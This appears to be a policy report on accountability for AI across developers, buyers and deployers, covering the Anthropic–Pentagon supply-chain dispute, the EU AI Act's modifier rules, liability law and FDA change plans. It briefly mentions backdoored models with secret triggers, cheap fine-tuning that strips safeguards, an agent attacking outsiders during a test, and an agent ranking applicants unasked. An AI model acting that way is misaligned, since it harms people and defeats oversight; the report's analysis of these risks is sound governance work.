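|---|---|---|
| Does a risk require hostile or covert conduct? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic change the Pentagon's Claude? | Not once it was in use | Yes, through each new version |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, though after the exclusion |
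| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users from getting work done. In one such incident, described in Lin's order, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

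Katsas also relied on a dispute about a military operation abroad. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about its use of Claude. Press reports in the court file identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

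The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but thought them irrelevant. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant. On that reading, a software firm that openly switched off a customer's licence for non-payment would seem to qualify as a risk, although the Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the firm was necessary for national security. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and required deceptive acts. Her reading is more natural because the list begins with "sabotage".

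The two courts can disagree about the definition because the laws they applied are worded differently. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording. Their rulings do conflict on motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument from timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200m in July 2025 and acted against it only when the negotiations failed.

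Lin pointed out that the limits on use were just as old, and that the Pentagon had praised Claude and granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance with those limits in place. Nobody had raised a supply-chain concern until the quarrel became public. The majority better explains why the Pentagon acted when it did, but Lin better explains why it went so far. A buyer that dislikes a contract can stop buying, but Hegseth told every military contractor to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this.

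Michael said on 3 September that the Pentagon and its contractors still had to treat Anthropic as a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The September ruling leaves that designation in place, but a California court struck down the broader measures. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision.

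In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

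### Who can change a model after the sale

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a Claude model on a Pentagon system. It cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so to change anything it has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

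The government's lawyers fell back on the narrower worry that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin was unconvinced, since the Pentagon tests each version and chooses when to install it. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had less choice than this suggests, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". At the hearing in May, Katsas said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

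Katsas is right that a buyer who needs the newest model depends on whoever trains it. A hospital could refuse updates to its X-ray tool for years, but an army whose enemies are upgrading their own AI cannot wait that long. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing Anthropic with a rival would leave the Pentagon just as dependent. Anthropic differed from its rivals in having said openly which uses it would not accept.

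The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in knowing beforehand what a new version will refuse to do. A contract could require the developer to list the refusals it has trained into each version, and to keep supporting the old version until the buyer has approved the new one. The developer would then answer for the changes it made and for describing them honestly, and the buyer would answer for putting the new model into service. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a complete break to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered anything less drastic.

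### What a buyer can do

Amodei conceded that the Pentagon knows more about military work when he wrote that his proposals came from understanding how Claude behaves and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. As the buyer, the Pentagon knows the mission, the data and the people who will read the output. It can test a model on scenarios from its own work, which the developer may not be allowed to see.

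A buyer can also act before any harm occurs, without a new law and without having to prove negligence or find a victim, as a lawsuit might require. If the seller's evidence is poor, the buyer can withhold its money, and a large customer can demand test results that the public would not get. In Bovens's terms, the seller is the actor and the procurement office is a forum that can readily impose a sanction.

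The democratic argument for regulators, that voters can remove a president, also supports public buyers. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. In an extreme case, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No army could accept that during an attack, so offering exceptions by telephone was a bad idea. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the limits.

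The Pentagon could have bought from someone else without giving Anthropic a security designation, and Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other vendors. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the appeals judges in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier.

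### What a buyer wants

Relying on a buyer for safety is weak because the buyer wants the product to work. A hospital that has waited a year for an X-ray tool does not want to find a reason to send it back. The Pentagon wanted Claude badly enough to threaten to take it by law, and it kept negotiating after calling Anthropic a threat. In April, during the designation dispute, the National Security Agency reportedly began using an early version of Mythos.

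Few buyers can inspect what they are buying. Even the Pentagon tests Claude mainly by giving it prompts and studying the answers. If a new version failed dangerously on one prompt in 100,000, a buyer that tried 10,000 realistic prompts would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. Ordinary prompts might never reveal the fault if someone had tied it to a secret trigger. A town council with no AI staff would rely almost entirely on the seller.

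The Pentagon's supporters have trouble defending its decision to exclude Anthropic for fear of a dangerous change. If the Pentagon's tests can find such a change, it had little reason to exclude the company. If they can't, testing before purchase is weak protection for any buyer, and the Pentagon is taking much the same risk with its other suppliers.

Buyers can also use their power to remove safeguards. The July 2025 contract was worth up to $200m over two years, or about $100m a year. Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures, if fully restored, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least 20 times the contract's annual value. A company may be willing to lose a $100m-a-year customer but unable to risk losing billions. The estimate is Anthropic's own and includes the broader measures that Lin struck down, but Hegseth threatened those measures before any court had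 ruled.

Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. That would be a loss for safety, because the public only learned which uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open when the negotiations became public.

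Competition between sellers strengthens the buyer's position further. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". He had an obvious reason to criticize a rival, but the incentive he described exists. If one developer refuses a use and another accepts it, the buyer gets what it wants and the careful developer loses the contract. Only a rule that binds the buyer, such as an act of Congress on autonomous weapons, would prevent this.

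### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by 26 November, so the explanations come from the press. Reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude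 played in the strike, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026).

Amodei's answer fits Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. It also shows the weakness of a limit that exists only in written terms. If a developer cannot find out whether its model helped select a school as a target, it cannot tell whether a customer has broken those terms.

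Anthropic's disputed limit would probably not have prevented the strike on the school. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, and Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military says people make the final decisions when it uses AI in Iran. If an officer approved the strike, the contract allowed it. But a human decision can mean very little at a rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target. An officer with that little time to check a machine's recommendation may become a moral crumple zone, like the radiologist with hundreds of scans a day.

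Who should answer depends on what went wrong, so the missing findings matter a great deal. If the target file was years out of date, the military should answer, because it was responsible for keeping the file current. If a commander ignored a warning, the commander should answer. Palantir would share responsibility if Maven did not show users how old its information was. Anthropic would share it if Claude misread the evidence, though the Pentagon had tested the model and chosen to use it for this work. In each case the Pentagon has something to explain, because it decided how fast to strike and how much checking to require.

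The families have almost nowhere to demand that explanation. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the main law for suing the US government over negligence, excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the D.C. Circuit gave similar protection to contractors who take part in combat activities under military command, and Palantir would probably rely on that ruling. That leaves military discipline, the Pentagon's own investigation and Congress. The Pentagon bought and used the system, holds the evidence and decides how much of it to publish.

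### Rules for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies must answer more of these questions before they use a system. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Both exclude national security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding troops, so they would not have covered Claude's use in targeting.

M-25-21 requires each agency to have a chief AI officer and sets minimum practices for high-impact uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The agency must test the system before using it and assess its likely effects in writing. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it and ensure that a human can intervene. Where appropriate,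 people harmed by a decision must be able to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices.

The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but must explain in writing why following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. The decision therefore has a named person responsible for it and someone that person answers to, both of whom are hard to find in the Minab case.

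M-25-22 covers agencies' AI contracts and has applied to new solicitations since the autumn of 2025. Agencies must stop sellers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and must avoid terms that would make it hard to change supplier. Contracts for high-impact systems must allow agencies to meet the minimum practices, for instance by giving them what they need to test and monitor the system after purchase. Agencies therefore have to negotiate for information before they sign.

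Both memoranda still appear to be in force. In December 2025, a third, M-26-04, added contract terms that require language models to be truthful and politically neutral. Through these terms, the government is using its buying power to change how models behave, much as the Pentagon did, but with a published rule that applies to every seller. Some cities go further and require elected councils to vote before the police can buy surveillance technology.

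The civilian rules also have a weak point, because chief AI officers are supposed to promote AI as well as control it, and the agency that wants a system also grants the waiver. The budget office that receives the reports is part of the White House. When Trump told every agency to drop Anthropic, several began to comply the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company "per POTUS" (on the president's orders). One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a rival's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract, although the dispute was about weapons and surveillance.

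## The EU AI Act: duties divided between developer, modifier and deployer

The Pentagon and Anthropic relied on a contract to divide responsibility for Claude, and went to court when they could not agree on its terms. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides much of this responsibility by law. It gives developers and deployers separate duties and specifies when a company that modifies someone else's system takes over the developer's duties. Many of these duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

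### One hiring tool and three companies

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^24 computing operations and sells access to an assistant that runs on it. A software firm uses the assistant to make a tool that compares CVs with a job description and returns a ranked shortlist. A retailer buys the tool to help it choose shop assistants. Schnurr (2026) works through several cases like this in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

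Under the Act, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the hiring tool, and the retailer is a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company that has someone else develop a system still counts as the provider if it puts the system on the market under its own name.

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A tool for selecting job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose, however simple its model. The same is true of certain systems used in education, policing and critical infrastructure.

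Article 16 lists the software firm's duties. The tool must meet the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Before selling it, the firm must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the tool meets those requirements. It must also sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool, as EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. If the tool later turns out to break the rules, the firm must fix, withdraw or recall it.

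For a hiring tool, the software firm carries out this assessment without an outside inspector. American frontier developers also assess their own models, but the AI Act sets the requirements for the hiring tool, so the software firm cannot loosen them when a test goes badly.

Article 26 sets out the retailer's duties. The retailer must follow the software firm's instructions and put competent people with authority in charge of oversight. If it controls the data that goes into the tool, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool and keep any logs it controls for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the retailer has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the software firm and the regulator.

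The retailer must report serious incidents too. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a tool that unlawfully ranks women below men could cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, whom this could harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain, then send the results to the regulator. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to do this assessment before using the hiring tool to recruit nurses, but the retailer would not, even though the tool could treat its applicants just as unfairly.

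The developer's duties concern the model. Under Article 53, it must document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*. The model in the example took 9 × 10^24, just below that threshold.

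### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same applies if a company changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, as the software firm did when it turned a general assistant into a hiring tool.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Schnurr's variations on a hiring tool show how uncertain this can be:

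| Change to the hiring tool | Who makes it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Also ranks current staff for promotion, using attendance records, and analyses applicants' videos | Retailer | Substantial, so the retailer becomes the provider |
| Ranks applicants for every job, not only shop work | Retailer | Unclear |
| Retrains on the past year's applications | Retailer | Unclear, unless the original assessment covered it |
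| Changes the scoring weights and the cut-off in the settings | Retailer | Unclear |
| Replaces the underlying model with a newer version | Software firm | Unclear, but the firm would need a new assessment if the change is substantial |

Changing a tool's settings can do harm even though it requires no new code or data. Suppose the tool as sold shortlists 30% of women and 32% of men. The retailer then gives more weight to unbroken employment, and the figures become 20% and 30%, because more of the women had taken time off to raise children. If the software firm's assessment covered that setting, the firm remains the provider. Otherwise, the retailer may have become the provider and would have to carry out a full assessment of a tool whose code it has never seen.

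Schnurr points out that the software firm can therefore influence who carries the burden. Assessing the tool for more settings and uses takes more work. A narrower assessment is cheaper for the firm but leaves more of the risk with its customers, who are usually less able to test the tool.

Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers the shortlisting rate for applicants over 50 by half a percentage point, the rate falls by five points in total, although no single update looks important. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically assess a series of updates together, but warns that this would cost companies more. A provider can also describe future changes in its original assessment, much as American makers of medical AI do.

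Once the retailer becomes the provider, the software firm is no longer the provider of that system, but it still has to help the retailer. Amendments in 2026 made this duty more specific. The European Commission's *Article 25* page now lists technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company that withholds this help can be fined up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized businesses).

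However, the original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The developer of the general assistant could easily add that statement to its standard terms. Another paragraph of Article 25, which has no such exception, requires companies that supply a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether a developer that forbids high-risk uses must still cooperate under that paragraph. The developer should have to if it knowingly keeps selling to a hiring firm, since otherwise it would earn money from a use while avoiding responsibility for it.

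An employer can end up with a hiring tool without setting out to build one. Staff in the retailer's personnel department might ask a general assistant to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates, and eventually to say whom to interview. Applying the high-risk rules to summarising would make thousands of ordinary employers providers, but limiting them to purpose-built tools would let an employer avoid them by ranking applicants in a chat window. The rules should probably apply once the assistant starts to score or rank people, because that is when it begins to influence who gets the job.

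### A third of the original computation

The European Commission has a different test for changes to a general-purpose model. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

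For the model in the example, a third of 9 × 10^24 is 3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose two companies train the model further, one much more than the other:

| Further training | Share of the original | Is the modifier a provider of the model? | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | 11% | Probably not | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^24 | 44% | Probably yes | 1.3 × 10^25 |

A modifier's obligations are limited to the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the company that uses 4 × 10^24 operations has to document its own changes but not the original developer's work. The model's total training compute is also above 10^25 operations, so the company would probably have to meet the systemic-risk duties too. If the original developer did the same extra training, the result would count as the same model under the guidelines, but the developer would still cross the systemic-risk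 threshold.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback threshold for a modifier that neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the developer used. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Using it can reverse the result in the example. The model there is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the fallback would be about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. The company used 1 × 10^24, about 30 times that amount, so it would become a provider only because the developer had not disclosed its figure.

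Few companies are likely to reach the ordinary threshold. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". A small firm therefore doesn't have to document a model just because it trained it on some medical vocabulary.

The threshold is a poor guide to safety because removing safeguards takes very little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, or one 500,000th of the threshold in the example. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, after which it complied with almost any harmful request. A company that switches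 off a filter or rewrites a model's standing instructions uses no training computation.

The Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, since the amount of computation used is only an indication of such a change. But its FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation, so a company could reasonably conclude that it can remove safeguards with less computation and not become a provider. The guidelines should say that deliberately removing a safeguard can count as a significant change however little computation it takes.

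Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that computation is easy to measure but often a poor proxy for harm, and they would regulate uses and their effects instead. The Act already does this for the hiring tool, where removing a safeguard can be a substantial modification however little computation it takes. Rules about uses help less when someone alters a model to write malicious software, because criminals do not tell regulators what they plan to do with it. Regulators therefore need to place some duty on whoever alters the model.

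### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. Of the three companies in the example, only the developer now has its main duties under the Act:

| Company | Answers for | Main supervisor | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The general-purpose model | EU AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
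| Software firm | Design and testing of the hiring tool | National regulator | 2 December 2027 |
| Retailer | Use and oversight of the hiring tool | National regulator | 2 December 2027 |

The Act's rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and on 2 December 2026 they expanded to cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers and deployers must support AI training for their staff.

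The delay gave companies and standards bodies more time, but it also left an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. These systems have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The software firm could launch its hiring tool in November 2027, leave the design alone and stay outside the rules indefinitely, which gives it a reason not to improve the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

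Other laws protect job applicants in the meantime. Employers must not discriminate, whether or not they use software, and data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A court might apply the same reasoning to a software firm whose ranking largely determines whom the retailer interviews.

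The Commission has also been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. About three weeks later it began sending companies questions about their safety practices. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among the recipients. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called the enforcement too weak, while Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, says the Act is adequate for autonomous agents. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell who is right.

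Supervision is also divided. A national regulator will oversee the hiring tool while the AI Office oversees the model inside it, so each may need information from the other to find the cause of a fault. If the developer sold its own hiring tool, the 2026 amendments would put both the tool and the model under the AI Office. The office could then inspect the developer's premises and, if the developer refused to cooperate, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

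### Who pays the person harmed

The AI Act's fines go to public budgets, so people who want compensation need another law. Some of them can use the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defect can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. The AI Act treats modifiers in much the same way.

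The directive also helps claimants who cannot examine how a product works. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves. A patient could have a claim if a faulty X-ray tool missed a tumour, but a woman whom the hiring tool unfairly rejected normally would not. A deployer that had not modified the product would generally not be liable under the directive.

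The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more of these cases. It applied to claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

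A rejected applicant can still use equality law, which requires the employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant has shown facts that suggest it. Finding those facts is difficult. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's highest court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a court could take the employer's silence into account. An applicant who knows only that a computer ranked her 83rd may not have enough evidence to require the employer to disprove discrimination.

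Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak are among the members of the European Parliament pointing out gaps in the law. Recently they have mainly been concerned about AI agents that attack outsiders, as OpenAI's did during a test. The hiring case is at least as good an argument for reviving the withdrawn proposal, because many more people apply for jobs than suffer a cyberattack by an escaped agent. The proposal's rules on evidence would help applicants most, because a presumption about causation is less useful to someone who cannot find out what the company did wrong.

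### Why the deployer should answer too

The retailer decides to let software rank its applicants, chooses the cut-off and sees whom it hires. It can stop using the tool the same day if something looks wrong. The software firm can test the tool on thousands of CVs, but it may never learn that one customer's managers reject everyone outside the top ten without reading further. As with the X-ray tool, which company can most easily prevent a fault depends on where the fault arises. Separate duties give each company a reason to look for faults in the part it controls.

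The applicant also deals only with the retailer and may not know the software firm exists. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when they are significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk AI. The retailer would have to explain the tool's part in the decision.

Many deployers seem unprepared for this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, says a common reaction to Article 26 is "That is the vendor's job". The article draws on one adviser's experience with deployers, so it cannot show how common the attitude is, but Brown's interviews with AI practitioners found something similar.

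A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), gives some indirect evidence about the two roles. It compares 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm since 2016 with 18,229 documents that 328 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires companies to tell investors about important risks. For 1,901 of the incidents, the study had filings from both before and after the harm.

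The researchers used AI models to decide who had been the provider and the deployer in each incident, following the definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act. They checked a sample of 100 incidents against a human's answers, which agreed closely. They then asked whether the company had warned investors about that type of harm before the incident:

| The company's role | Incidents whose type of harm it had disclosed beforehand |
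|---|---|
| Provider only | 58% |
| Provider and deployer | 38% |
| Deployer only | 24% |

Deployers warned about the harm less than half as often as providers. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this may be because deployers rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI. If so, Article 26 is useful because it makes deployers monitor the particular system they use.

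But the percentages measure warnings to investors, so they do not show which role caused more harm or took more care. A few companies may account for part of the gap. Tesla, for example, had disclosed the type of harm in 93% of its incidents, mostly because it had long warned about accidents involving its driver-assistance features. The sample also left out companies that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, and incident databases depend on what journalists report.

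The study also suggests that responsibility is harder to trace for deployers and component suppliers than for providers. When two AI models coded the same incidents, they agreed less often about the deployer than about the provider. Counting companies that had supplied only a component, such as the underlying model, added 53 incidents to the 1,901. News reports about an unfair hiring tool, for example, probably seldom mention whose model it runs on, though such suppliers may also be involved in few incidents.

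### A duty to explain without the evidence

Even a conscientious retailer may be unable to explain a rejection. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (IAPP, November 2026) that the organisation with the legal duty often lacks the technical evidence. Companies commonly record what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but often fail to record the model version, its instructions, the settings and the later steps that produced the final result. The supplier may also have replaced the model since then, so running the same CV again could give a different ranking.

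Article 26 only partly solves this problem, because the retailer can still be accountable for a decision it cannot explain. Suppose the tool rejects an applicant in March, and in October she learns that the retailer hired almost no women. If the retailer deletes its logs after six months, as the Act allows unless another law requires longer, the record of her ranking is gone in September. Even if the retailer keeps the log, it might not show that the developer updated the model in February.

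A fault may also arise from the way two systems interact. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarms on the ward. If the maker of the risk system recalibrates it, the alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Each provider could show that its own product had passed its assessment.

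Agents make responsibility even harder to trace. A manager might ask an agent to "organise next week's interviews", and the agent might rank the applicants without being told to. Schnurr doubts that Article 25 suits such a case, because nobody deliberately changed the system's purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that agents widen the gaps between what developers, system providers and deployers know. The manager should still be accountable for whom the company interviews. But the developer should have to explain why the agent could rank applicants without the manager's approval, because the manager had no reason to expect it.

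Better records would help in all these cases. The written agreement that Article 25 requires between a provider and its suppliers could require the developer to announce each model update and keep old versions available for testing. The software firm could then give the retailer a dated record of every change. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, but a small software firm has little bargaining power with a large developer. A legal duty to keep version records for as long as an applicant can sue would be more reliable.

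## Medical AI: model changes approved in advance

The EU AI Act lets a company describe future changes to a high-risk system in its original assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version for medical devices. The maker of an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan that lists expected updates and explains how the maker will test them. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can release those updates without applying again.

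The FDA needed a way to approve changes in advance because it reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. That works for a hip implant, but a company can retrain an X-ray reader every month, and a significant change normally needs a new application. Waiting for approval can also harm patients. If an update would help hospitals find ten more lung cancers a month, a five-month review would leave 50 of them undetected.

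The FDA proposed change plans in 2019. It approved the first as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote change plans into law in December 2022.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the current edition (August 2025) keeps them.

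In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change and the reason for it. The maker also states how often it expects to update the model, whether software or staff will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.

For each change, the modification protocol explains how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test it against set pass marks, and release the update, including what the maker will tell users. The maker must keep its test data separate from its training data. If an update fails and the maker cannot fix the problem within the plan, it must record the failure and withhold the update.

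In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and together. Small losses can add up, so the FDA also expects the maker to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan allows an update to lower the share of cancers a tool detects by up to three percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could each lose two points and all pass, lowering detection from 90% to 80%. If the maker also compared each version with the original, the second update would fail because it would be four points below the original.

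### Retraining for a new scanner

Suppose the X-ray tool from the earlier examples finds 90% of lung cancers on the scanners it was approved for. Hospitals start buying a new scanner, and the software firm wants to retrain the tool on images from that scanner. Under its plan, the firm will test the retrained tool on X-rays from several hospitals that supplied no training data. It will release the update only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of cancers found on the new scanner is above 85% and the tool has not become worse on the old scanners.

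The firm tests 300 patients with confirmed cancer and the tool finds 264 of them, or 88%. The interval starts at about 84%, so the update fails. If the tool had found 528 of 600 patients, the rate would also be 88%, but the interval would start just above 85% and the update would pass. The plan therefore has to fix the number of patients beforehand, or the firm could keep adding patients until the update passed.

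The FDA's guidance includes a similar case, a tool that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Applying the guidance to the lung-cancer tool gives these results:

| Change | New application? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new data to find more cancers | No, if the plan covers it and the update passes |
| Add the new scanner | No, on the same conditions |
| Add the patient's age as an input | Probably not, on the same conditions |
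| Use a different method from the planned one to decide who really had cancer | Yes |
| Flag collapsed lungs as well | Yes |
| Send results directly to patients | Yes |
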